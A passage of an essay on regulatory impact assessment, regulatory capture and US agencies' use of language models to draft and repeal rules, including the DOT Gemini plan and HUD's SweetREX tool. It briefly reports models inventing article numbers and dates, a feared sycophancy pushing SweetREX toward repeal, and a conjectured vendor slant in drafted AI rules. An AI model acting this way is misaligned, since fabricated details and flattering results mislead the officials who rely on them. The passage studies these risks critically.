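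Parker's objection is strong against the tallies, because about half of the EPA assessments gave no monetary value for any benefits. It is weaker against Hahn and Dudley's study, which records missing figures as missing, not as zero. The study's scores are reasonable evidence that agencies were not following their instructions, but they are weak evidence about whether the rules were good, and they cannot show whether anyone read the analysis before deciding.

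Language models will make these scores harder to interpret. When people wrote every assessment, a missing section suggested that nobody had done that analysis. Now that a model can quickly fill in every section, a complete assessment is no longer much evidence that an agency compared its options.

### Accounts from inside

Interviews and case studies give more direct evidence of how decisions are made. Richard Williams, a former economist at the US Food and Drug Administration, interviewed economists at federal health and safety agencies for a 2008 paper. Some could name rules that their work had improved. They also described managers who chose a rule first and then expected the economists to support it. Economists have an interest in being heard, so they may overstate how often they were wrongly overruled. But few other people would know when an analysis began and who asked for the numbers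 to change.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner reached a similar conclusion from a single case, EPA's assessment of its 2005 Clean Air Interstate Rule, which was meant to reduce power station pollution that drifts across state borders. Wagner called the assessment "advocacy dressed up as policy analysis", arguing that EPA had written it to defend the chosen rule and had neglected the alternatives. The forecast benefits were many times the costs, but a stricter limit might have been better still, and an assessment built around one option is badly suited to testing that. Her objection is that the assessment was slanted by what it left out, so it would hold even if every published number were correct.

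In a 2009 study of how several European governments and the European Commission used assessments, Julia Hertin and colleagues found few cases of officials using the evidence directly to choose a policy. More often, officials used it for political purposes, such as supporting a position that a department already held. The European Policy Centre's *Assessing the assessors* describes an early evaluation of the Commission's system with similar results. The evaluators found that officials did not use assessments consistently through the policy process, and the think tank attributed this partly to departments that resented the time and resources assessments took.

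In a 2012 study of more than a hundred major US rules, Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall tested whether rules with more informative assessments had higher net benefits, as one would expect if good analysis led to good decisions. They found no link. Politics seemed to matter more, since net benefits were higher for rules that attracted few public comments and that agencies had not rushed out at the end of a presidency.

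This result fits the view that analysis rarely changes decisions, but does not prove it. The net benefits were the agencies' own forecasts, which have often been wrong. The data also leave out any bad rules that agencies dropped because of the analysis. Agencies may also analyse a rule more thoroughly because they expect opposition, in which case the most contested rules would have the most informative assessments.

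A 2016 study by Costa and colleagues, cited by Shrader and Mechanick, found that US agencies cite more scientific evidence for rules that attract more political or media attention. Shrader and Mechanick read this as a sign that agencies strengthen their justification when they expect scrutiny. But a conscientious agency would also take more care over an important rule, so we cannot tell from this pattern alone whether the extra evidence informed the decision or only justified it. The same doubt applies to the finding that EU assessments improve as the expected cost of a proposal rises.

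### The EU's omnibus packages

The European Commission has recently proposed several major laws without an impact assessment. Many belong to "omnibus" packages, each of which amends several laws at once, mostly to reduce burdens on business. The Commission has proposed twelve such packages since February 2025, according to *Simpler rules, faster?* (2026), a report on a debate held by SEAP, a professional association of lobbyists.

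The first package, Omnibus I, cut back two corporate sustainability laws, one requiring large companies to report on their social and environmental effects and the other requiring them to look for and address abuses in their supply chains. The Commission presented the proposal on 26 February 2025, when demanding new obligations were about to take effect. It had given its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

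Civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Her inquiry also covered two November 2023 proposals on migrant smuggling and a March 2024 proposal to loosen environmental conditions for farmers after widespread protests. The Commission had called all of them urgent and skipped the impact assessments. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), Anjinho found that the shortcomings, taken together, amounted to maladministration.

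The Commission replied that its rules on assessment are not legally binding and are working tools that allow exceptions. It argued that companies needed the relief in Omnibus I quickly, and that a slower process would have left them uncertain for longer about which obligations applied. It also said it had collected the relevant evidence and consulted those affected. For the farm proposal, it argued that the scale of the protests left no time for an assessment or a public consultation.

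Anjinho accepted that the Commission needs some freedom to decide what is urgent. But its reasons for urgency ranged from economic competitiveness to migration trends and street protests, and she concluded that under so broad a reading, anything could be urgent if the Commission's leaders said so. The Commission had also kept poor records of its decisions to skip the usual steps. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) notes that in these cases the requests to skip steps came from the Deputy Secretary-General and the political level, not from the departments preparing the proposals. This is the strongest public evidence that policy decisions came before the analysis, though it does not prove it.

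When the Commission skips an assessment, it is supposed to publish an "analytical document" setting out its evidence within three months. For the farm proposal, it took more than nine months. By then the changes had been law for seven months, so the document came too late to inform the votes in the Parliament and Council.

The complainants also alleged that the document for Omnibus I was slanted. They said it did little more than list what business associations had asked for and explain how the Commission had balanced those requests against the law's aims. The Commission also relied on its original assessment of the supply chain law, which had supported a broad scope and firm obligations. The complainants asked how the same study could now support cutting both back. They argued that if circumstances had changed enough to reverse the policy, the Commission should have gathered new evidence.

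Anjinho found that the Commission had failed to consult a broad and balanced range of people on Omnibus I and the farm proposal. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, found that large companies and those linked to US interests were over-represented in the consultations on Omnibus I. However, the Ombudsman's inquiry was about procedure and did not establish that the proposals were bad or that a full assessment would have changed them.

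The European Commission responded with new rules in April 2026. It now promises an assessment for urgent proposals with significant effects "where feasible", and says it will record and explain every exemption. Its tests of urgency include shocks or crises, legal deadlines and the consequences of waiting, but also a "political context creating a need for urgent action". In exceptional cases, one commissioner can waive the usual steps, and the Commission can still publish its analysis up to three months after the proposal. In the farm case, an analysis published at that deadline would have come too late, because the law passed less than two months after the Commission proposed it.

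Nobody outside the Commission's leadership checks the claim of urgency in advance. Verfassungsblog notes that the new rules exclude the Regulatory Scrutiny Board from reviewing it. The commissioner who grants the waivers is also responsible for simplification, and the complainants pointed out that nobody else is named to decide on a waiver when that commissioner is in charge of the proposal.

In her decision closing the cases on 23 June 2026, Anjinho called the "political context" test too vague and said the Commission had not done enough to stop urgent law-making from becoming normal in the EU. The Commission's promises to keep records seemed to cover only requests from departments, although the requests in these cases had come from the top. She also doubted its plan to rely mainly on a "call for evidence", which asks for information at the start, before people can see and criticise the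 Commission's preferred option.

The Commission has since issued the new handbook that puts these changes into practice. Anjinho has said she will judge the revised rules by how the Commission applies them, based on future complaints, so the dispute is still open. ClientEarth, one of the groups involved, has challenged the later omnibus packages on chemicals, food and the environment on similar grounds.

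Some supporters of simpler rules also object to the procedure. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026) supports simplification but asks for stronger evidence and more democratic scrutiny. Speakers at SEAP's debate agreed that urgent procedures should be the exception. Some participants thought Omnibus I had brought real relief to business, but companies that had prepared early for the sustainability rules felt penalised when the rules changed.

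In November 2026 the Commission estimated that the twelve packages and related measures could save more than €22 billion a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026). This figure covers only savings. A full assessment would also have had to estimate what the public would lose if companies reported less or checked their suppliers less often.

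Language models weaken the Commission's main excuse, which was lack of time. A model could have drafted an assessment of the farm proposal within days, using existing studies. It could not have consulted farmers and environmental groups, or produced evidence that nobody had collected. A quick draft would also have had little value if the Commission had asked for it only after settling the proposal.

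### Cases where analysis made a difference

The best-known American example is lead in petrol. In the early 1980s the EPA was considering looser limits on lead. Its economists then estimated that the health benefits of removing most of the lead would far exceed the cost to refiners, and in 1985 the agency ordered a cut from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1. The analysis came early enough to affect the decision and pushed the agency towards a stricter rule. The assessment also scored highly on Hahn and Dudley's questions, and Morgenstern had separately judged it to be of high quality.

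The case comes from a collection of EPA case studies that Morgenstern edited in 1997. Shrader and Mechanick cite it, along with two later works, as evidence that officials choose more beneficial options when they have analysis to consult, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal. People tend to write up the rules on which analysis succeeded, and those who worked on a rule may exaggerate their own influence. The cases show that analysis can change a rule, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

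Analysis can also matter after the decision. Shrader and Mechanick report a 2025 study by Carrigan and colleagues, who found that US rules with better analysis were more likely to survive a court challenge. Well-prepared agencies may write both better analysis and better rules, so the analysis may not fully explain the result. Still, the prospect of a lawsuit gives an agency a reason to do the analysis before it issues a rule, because US courts generally disregard reasons that an agency invents afterwards.

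Others defend assessments even when the decision came first. A government that must publish its reasons has to state its assumptions, and people who disagree can test them. If the assessment of the filter rule uses only the 3 percent discount rate, the factories' economists can redo the calculation at 7 percent. Shrader and Mechanick argue that analysis gives experts a chance to contest an agency's claims and sometimes starts a wider public debate. Hahn and Dudley accept that assessments may increase openness and debate, which the scores they give assessments do not measure.

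This defence is persuasive only if critics see the assumptions while they can still change the outcome. It works fairly well in the United States, where public comment comes before the final rule. It fails when a government publishes its reasons after the vote, as the Commission did with the farm law. Critics also need enough time and expertise to rework the figures. A department that can generate hundreds of pages of supporting analysis in an afternoon could easily give them more than they can check.

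## How regulated interests shape rules, and where models enter

Firms can also give an agency more material than it can check, and much of what an agency knows about an industry comes from the industry itself. Economists and lawyers have studied industry's influence on regulators for half a century as part of the theory of regulatory capture. Language models could strengthen that influence in several ways, though most of these are still conjecture.

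### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can offer an industry cash, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected firms to prefer limits on new competitors over cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it. US quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, but the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Informed voters would have rejected the quotas in a referendum, but voters leave such questions to representatives, and each voter loses too little from any one scheme to study it.

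Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. The test fitted this equation to the states' figures:

weight limit = a + b × farm trucks + c × length of rail haul + d × good roads

Farm trucks are measured per 1,000 farm workers, and good roads by the percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, and railways had less to fear from trucks on long hauls, so weight limits should be higher in states with more farm trucks (b) and longer rail hauls (c). They should also be higher in states with better roads (d), since heavy trucks do more damage to poor roads. All three coefficients were positive. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks,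 where the estimate for roads was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The regulated industry here was trucking, and the limits often helped its rivals. The test is therefore better evidence that organised interests influence rules than that industries usually control their own regulators. An essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture", although later writers came to identify his article with it.

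### Capture through information

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a kind of capture that can happen even when officials are determined to resist it. A US agency must consider every comment it receives, and a court may overturn a rule if the agency has not answered a serious technical objection. Each detailed comment is a legal risk for the agency, and firms don't have to keep their comments short. As comments accumulate, groups with little money can no longer afford to read them and drop out, so the agency hears mostly from firms. Wagner argues that this capture can happen even if no firm intends it.

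Agencies also depend on industry for facts. In a study of hazardous waste rules, Cary Coglianese interviewed an EPA official who said that without early help from industry, the agency would write "rules that are ridiculous". A company official described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with supporting data, and giving it to the agency before the agency had properly started its own. In the chimney filter example, suppose only the factories know what the filters cost. If they report 130 million instead of 100 million, the net benefit of 19 million at a 3 percent discount rate becomes a loss of 11 million, and nobody at the agency can show the figure is wrong.

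Several studies have counted who takes part in US rulemaking.

| Rules studied | Industry | Public interest side |
|---|---|---|
| EPA limits on toxic air pollution (preliminary figures in Wagner) | Over 76% of comments; took part in every rule | 5% of comments; took part in fewer than half the rules (includes state and local regulators) |
| EPA hazardous waste rules, 1988–1991 (Coglianese) | Nearly 60% of participants; took part in 96% of rules | 4% of participants; national environmental groups took part in 44% of rules |
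| 40 little-noticed rules from four agencies (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) | 57% of comments | Non-governmental organisations sent 22% of comments, of which public interest groups were a small part |

The imbalance was much larger before EPA published a proposal. In the preliminary air pollution figures, the agency recorded an average of 153 meetings, calls and letters with industry per rule at this stage, 9 with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public interest groups. Wagner writes in her article that industry had more than 700 times as many contacts as public interest groups, but these averages give a ratio of about 220 to 1. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), the finished study, covers 90 rules, according to a review on Jotwell, and follows them from before the proposal until after the final rule.

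Comments were also associated with changes to the rules. After the comment period, EPA made an average of more than ten changes weakening each air pollution rule and two strengthening it. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee likewise found that agencies changed their rules in the direction business commenters wanted. In both studies, the number of comments was the best predictor of influence.

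Lobbying continues when a rule reaches OIRA, the White House office that reviews it. In a 2015 study of more than 1,500 rules, Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee found that a rule was more likely to change during review when groups had lobbied the office. Change was especially likely when only businesses had lobbied, but Haeder and Yackee found no such pattern when only public interest groups had.

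None of these studies proves capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars often allege it on weak evidence. By their standard, a researcher has to say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended and caused the move. Counting comments cannot establish any of these things. If an engineer tells EPA that a monitoring device fails at high temperatures and EPA drops the device from the rule, the change would count as a weakening even if it made the rule better. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro considers the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill a clear case, because the regulator failed badly and the industry had considerable influence over it, but finds other cases much harder to judge.

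### Bills copied from interest groups

Interest groups can write bills for legislators to introduce. In a 2019 investigation, *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with "model" bills that companies and campaign groups had written. Over eight years, legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from these texts, and more than 2,100 had become law.

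The danger of copied bills is that legislators may not know who wrote the words or why a definition leaves something out. Copying doesn't make a bill bad, and groups of all political leanings supply model texts. Language models could make a bill's origin harder to discover. The investigators found copies by matching wording, and a lobbyist can now ask a language model to reword a bill while keeping its legal effect. A legislator could also copy a group's text by accident. If a language model's training data contain hundreds of near-identical bills on asbestos claims, a request for a new bill on the subject may well produce the same provisions. Accidental copying of this kind is conjecture, but researchers could test for it by running bills written by language models through the same kind of software.

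### Mass comments

The best-known case of suspected AI comments concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in southern California. In June 2025 its board considered rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance, and heat pumps were to reach 90 percent of sales by 2036. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while most items receive fewer than ten. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

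Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, which advertised itself as an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. Headlines such as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* described the comments as AI-generated. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Nobody has published evidence that settles whether the campaign used AI.

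The evidence that some comments were fake is stronger. District staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on comments, and five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about it. Several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address, and one message thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. But five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were fake, especially since people who had not written may have been more likely to answer.

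It is also uncertain whether the comments changed the vote. Klink, a consultant with an incentive to credit the platform, said in a sponsored article that it "made the ultimate difference". Insiders at the district told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have affected the outcome.

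A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where air district staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the letters against the rule, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council was campaigning against the rule, though the council would not say what the money was for. The use of AI is again in dispute. The Common Sense Coalition, which campaigned on the Bay Area rules through a company that advertises AI, denies having used any, according to a correction in the Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*.

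The Bay Area letters asked the district to do more socioeconomic analysis before enforcing the rule. More analysis might have improved the rule, but it also takes time, which helps anyone who profits from delay. The council wanted such studies for all the district's future rules, and environmental advocates said this could help refineries too.

California has responded with two laws. The first, which the California Assembly (2026) lists as signed in July, bans organisations that employ lobbyists from creating a false impression of public support or opposition, and from using people's names without permission when writing to state officials. It applies whether or not they use AI. The second, signed on 30 September, bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), still lets people use AI for their own comments,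 provided they don't send many more than an ordinary person would. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, cited the 20,000 comments as apparently AI-generated. If CiviClick's denial is true, the second law would not have stopped that campaign.

Fake form letters are an old tactic, and an agency can group identical ones and answer them together. Comments that each make a different technical argument would be a more serious problem, because US agencies have to answer arguments rather than count votes. Wagner cites one EPA rule that drew 481 commenters. In a single week, agency staff spent 1,600 hours processing the comments and a contractor spent another 800, or about five hours per commenter in total. At that rate, a thousand more comments, each with its own technical argument, would take 5,000 hours,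 or about two and a half years of one person's work. A company could produce them with a language model in a day. No published case shows a company doing this to a federal agency. Agencies have begun to use models themselves to sort comments.

### Dependence on vendors

An agency that uses a commercial language model depends on a company for its analysis as well as for its data. Officials cannot inspect the data the model was trained on or the ratings its developer used to adjust it. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, point out that a politician can judge a human adviser by past work and known loyalties. A model has no such history, and its biases can change when the vendor releases a new version.

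Such a change could affect an impact assessment. Suppose an agency uses a model to estimate how many factories would close without the filter rule. By the time a court or scrutiny body examines the estimate, the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model, and its replacement may give a different number for the same prompt. If the agency kept only the answer, nobody can repeat the calculation.

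An agency's contract with the vendor largely determines what the agency can check. Useful terms would let it test the model, publish the results, keep every prompt and answer, and keep a fixed version of the model for as long as someone may challenge the rule. They would also stop the vendor from training on confidential information that regulated firms supply. US policy only partly supports such checks. The July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* makes political neutrality a condition of federal contracts for language models. Vendors can meet part of this condition by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give the model. But the order tells agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, where practicable.

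Low introductory prices can deepen this dependence. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each supply their models to agencies for $1 for a year. An agency that reorganises its work around a nearly free product may find it hard to leave when the price rises. Customers have long depended on office software vendors in the same way, but there is no public evidence that any of these vendors has used that dependence to influence a rule.

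An agency can instead run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. It can then keep one version indefinitely and doesn't have to send drafts to a vendor. The agency still can't see the training data, and in Lucau and Voicu's test the open-weight models did worse than the commercial ones.

### When the vendor is the regulated industry

AI companies have a more direct interest when an agency uses their models to write rules for AI. Suppose officials ask a company's model to draft a rule requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI systems. The rule needs a threshold for which systems count, and a slightly different threshold could exempt the company or burden only its rivals. The company could influence the threshold its model drafts through training or standing instructions. Depending on the contract, its staff might also be able to read the agency's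 prompts and learn what the government is planning before the public does.

All of this is conjecture. The nearest evidence is research that Lucau and Voicu cite, in which models grading texts scored their own writing higher. A model that favors its own writing may not favor the company that made it. Officials could look for bias toward the company by giving models from several companies the same instructions for a rule on AI and comparing the thresholds, exemptions and cost estimates. Even if the models agreed, they could share a bias, since every AI company may gain from light regulation.

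Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, sees a broader conflict of interest in the government's enthusiasm for AI, arguing that the technology industry wrote the Trump administration's AI plan and benefits from it. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking, but its complaint about the plan concerns ordinary lobbying, which does not depend on what a model writes.

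### Political slant and ignorance

Most language models lean left on political questionnaires. Lucau and Voicu cite one study in which most of 24 models gave left-of-centre answers and another in which 76 percent of 43 models preferred the Democrats in the 2024 US presidential race. Other research found that a model's leaning can change with the language of the question. Questionnaires are a poor guide to how a model will draft rules, though, because a model whose answers favour stricter pollution limits may still write whatever exemption an official requests.

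Lucau and Voicu instead used real bills, asking six models to write the official explanations that accompany 15 Romanian legislative proposals. Each model wrote five explanations per bill, for a total of 450. Another language model compared these with the real explanations and scored them from 1 to 5. Three commercial models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged between 4.63 and 4.64 for overall closeness. Three open-weight Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00.

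The six models did best on bills that put EU directives into Romanian law or made procedural changes, averaging 4.53. They did worse on unusual local proposals, scoring 3.93 on a bill that set aside money for a particular religious institution. For such bills, they gave plausible reasons that were not the real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often identified the right kinds of argument but supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates. A busy legislator would probably miss such errors, because the rest of the text looks competent.

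Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local circumstances is a greater danger than a stable political bias. Their experiment supports the concern about ignorance better than the comparison with bias, because they did not score the explanations for political slant and so cannot say how much there was. The grading model also never gave a score below 3 and tended to score longer answers higher, and the commercial models wrote at least about twice as much as the others. The sample of fifteen bills is small, and newer models may know more about Romanian politics.

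A high score isn't entirely reassuring either, because the models received a finished proposal and had to supply the reasons for it. They were good at this, but justifying a decision after it has been made takes the same skill. The explanations they tried to match may also have been after-the-fact justifications.

A model could also absorb slant from past lobbying. If its training data include the public files on air pollution rules, where industry wrote three-quarters of the comments, it may have learned industry's objections more thoroughly than anyone else's. An official who asked it for the main issues with a new rule would then get the issues industry would raise. This is a guess, and the slant would be opposite to the one found in questionnaires. Government efforts to remove slant can also introduce it. Skerry calls the 2025 order on neutrality a "bogus attempt" to justify putting Grok,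 the model from Elon Musk's company, into federal agencies. Whoever decides what counts as neutral gains some influence over every analysis the model writes.

### What models offer agencies and small groups

Language models could also weaken capture by making analysis cheaper for people who couldn't afford it. Wagner found that final air pollution rules averaged 39 pages, with some over 200, and involved disputes over an average of 27 issues each. A neighbourhood group can't pay an engineer and a lawyer to go through such a rule, but it can ask a model which exemptions would affect its street. The California committee noted that AI already helps people draft comments and prepare testimony, and may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed California's second law because they feared it would create barriers to participation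 and do little about fraud.

A couple in Britain built Objector, a service that uses AI to find grounds for objecting to planning applications and write the letters, after spending hundreds of hours opposing an application themselves. It gives residents some of the help that developers buy from consultants. It also makes objecting to new housing much easier, and experts have warned that the planning system could stall.

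Models could also help agencies. When a company delivers a 300-page draft regulation, an understaffed agency may adopt much of it because nobody has time to write an alternative. With a model, an official could compare the draft with rules in other countries, recalculate its cost estimates and write a competing version within days. If only the factories know what a filter actually costs, the agency would still need the power to demand invoices, or an independent engineer to inspect the chimneys.

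Low-cost AI help can also be poor. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that Ireland's Commissioner, who decides appeals over access to environmental records, stopped accepting them by email in 2026 after receiving AI-written material that was sometimes wrong or irrelevant. An official in the Commissioner's office wrote that some appeals were so long that staff risked missing the real point. The office said it had no evidence of automated appeals, so these problems apparently came from people using AI on their own behalf.

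Companies can use the same models, and they have data to put into them and specialists to correct the output. Cheaper analysis will narrow the gap between small groups and industry only if it helps small groups more. It is most likely to do so with reading long documents and writing formal comments. It will help less before a proposal exists, when EPA had 153 contacts with industry per air pollution rule and fewer than one with public interest groups. A model can write a good letter at that stage only if the group knows that a rule is coming.

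## How agencies have used models to write and repeal rules

Officials at agencies in the United States have begun to try language models for drafting new rules, choosing old rules to repeal and sorting public comments. Most of the evidence comes from presentations, instructions to staff and employees' accounts, so what officials wanted from the models is better documented than what the models produced.

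### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six employees, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover areas including aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals, and a complex rule can take years to write. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he wanted rules that were "good enough" and said, "We're flooding the zone." The target was to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA's review in 30 days.

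More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed some keywords and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency publishes to present and explain a planned rule. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the words that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations and bind people.

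A draft like the one Gemini produced in the demonstration might well contain 80 to 90 percent of the words in a finished notice, because the explanation is usually much longer than the rule. But it leaves out the part that says who must do what. The explanation is where an agency gives its reasons, and US courts judge a rule largely by those reasons, though an employee remembered the presenter dismissing most of it as "word salad". The explanation in the demonstration draft is also doubtful. A few keywords contain no evidence or argument, so any reasons in it came from Gemini. An official who adopted those reasons would be deciding to regulate first and justifying the decision afterwards, perhaps without noticing.

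The presenter wasn't worried about errors, because staff would correct them. The department had by then lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* argues that the department is going beyond supporting its staff and that the models will make the decisions. The reported facts don't quite establish this. The article quotes a remark about people merely monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions", but a cybersecurity official made the remark at a separate event on adopting AI, and the drafting plan keeps staff as reviewers. Still, a reviewer with a few days to check a long draft will probably leave most of the model's choices in place.

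Little is publicly known about what has come of the plan. By January the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished, according to an employee briefed on it. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was leading a federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". In April *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) still described the drafting as a reported plan. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that by August the department's published AI plans included a narrower use, a system that categorises public comments and detects their sentiment.

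The department was already loosening rules quickly. A separate ProPublica investigation, which does not mention AI, found that the department's pipeline regulator had published 23 proposals under the new administration, more than in the previous four years. Most were deregulatory, and one quoted wording suggested by trade associations. A department spokesman said that cutting duplicative and outdated rules helps staff concentrate on enforcing the important ones. Faster drafting would let the department do more of what its leaders already want, including adopting industry's wording.

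### How SweetREX was designed to work

SweetREX, a tool for repealing rules at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk first led. It is named after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who until recently had been a third-year university student. Sweet told colleagues that the tool mainly used Gemini, according to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government*.

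Natanson and colleagues (2025), in the *Washington Post*, described a DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025 with a plan to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The plan divided about 200,000 regulations into those the law did not require (50 percent), those it required (38 percent) and those it did not require but agencies needed (12 percent). According to the presentation, a DOGE tool had made "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. Three HUD employees confirmed that an AI tool had reviewed at least hundreds of lines of regulation.

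In 2026 Democracy Forward, a non-profit legal organisation, obtained slides and staff instructions from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) through a freedom of information request. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* describes the process from the first search to the final rule.

**Finding rules to delete.** A prompt of more than 8,000 words gave the model nine criteria for flagging a provision:

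1. It lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute.
2. It raises serious constitutional concerns.
3. It rests on an unlawful delegation of Congress's power.
4. It addresses a major social, political or economic issue without clear authority.
5. It imposes significant private costs that appear to outweigh the public benefits.
6. It harms the national interest by impeding innovation or economic development.
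7. It places undue burdens on small or private businesses.
8. It merely repeats the statute.
9. It classifies people by race.

According to the instructions, these criteria come from a 2025 presidential order on deregulation and from *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The fifth criterion requires a cost-benefit judgement, but a slide on what the model receives mentions only statutory material. Without data on costs or benefits, the model would have to rely on the wording of the rule and what it learned in training.

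The model's findings went into a spreadsheet with one row for each section of the regulations. Staff could agree, disagree or exclude a section from the exercise, for instance because another rulemaking already covered it. Under the instructions, deletion was "the default case". Officials who wanted to keep a provision that the model recommended deleting were asked for about three to four sentences on why it was essential. About one sentence was enough to delete a provision that the model recommended keeping, even if the model had classified it as required by statute. Officials who accepted both a proposed deletion and the model's reason for it did not have to explain anything.

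Suppose the chimney filter rule went through this process. The statute lets the agency limit smoke but does not mention filters, so the model marks the rule as not required. An official who agrees moves to the next row, while one who disagrees has to write a short defence, and perhaps dozens more for other rules. The process never requires anyone to calculate the rule's net benefit, which is 19 million at a 3 percent discount rate.

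"Not required" is also a poor test of whether a rule is useful, because Congress often authorises agencies to make rules and leaves the details to them. Repealing a rule can even increase the burden on business. In *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, Silver gives the example of a rule he helped write at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which bans mortgage lenders from tying loan officers' pay to a loan's terms. The statute behind the rule is far more onerous and would apply automatically if the rule were repealed.

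SweetREX drafted the public documents from the spreadsheet and included staff explanations of changes. The guide told staff that the model would do this, and asked them to explain changes as they would to a co-worker. The advantage over the Transportation Department's demonstration is that the published reason could be the one an official actually had. But a model can easily expand one sentence into several pages, and nobody would have considered the added reasons when deciding to delete the provision.

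According to one slide, "basic economic impact" will be included, and "complex economic impact" will follow in about a month. Staff using the tool would already have chosen which provisions to delete before this fuller analysis existed. The analysis could have changed their minds, but the workflow has no step for them to compare the results and choose again.

After the comment period, the tool would group comments by argument, and staff would select the arguments they believed should be in the final rule. A few minutes later, they would receive a draft of that rule by email. Another slide refers to selecting "substantive" arguments, which could simply mean setting aside irrelevant ones, as agencies may do. However, the same step would let officials leave out a strong objection. The process also has no step, between selecting arguments and drafting the final rule, for considering whether the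 comments have weakened the case for repeal.

Several of these choices build in post-hoc justification, because deletion is the default, keeping a rule takes more work than deleting it, and the fuller economic analysis comes after the decision. One slide advertises that the model's findings will "protect you in court". FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a person familiar with the documents who fears that sycophancy would push the results further towards repeal. It also notes that the tool's promoters presented staff as in control at every step.

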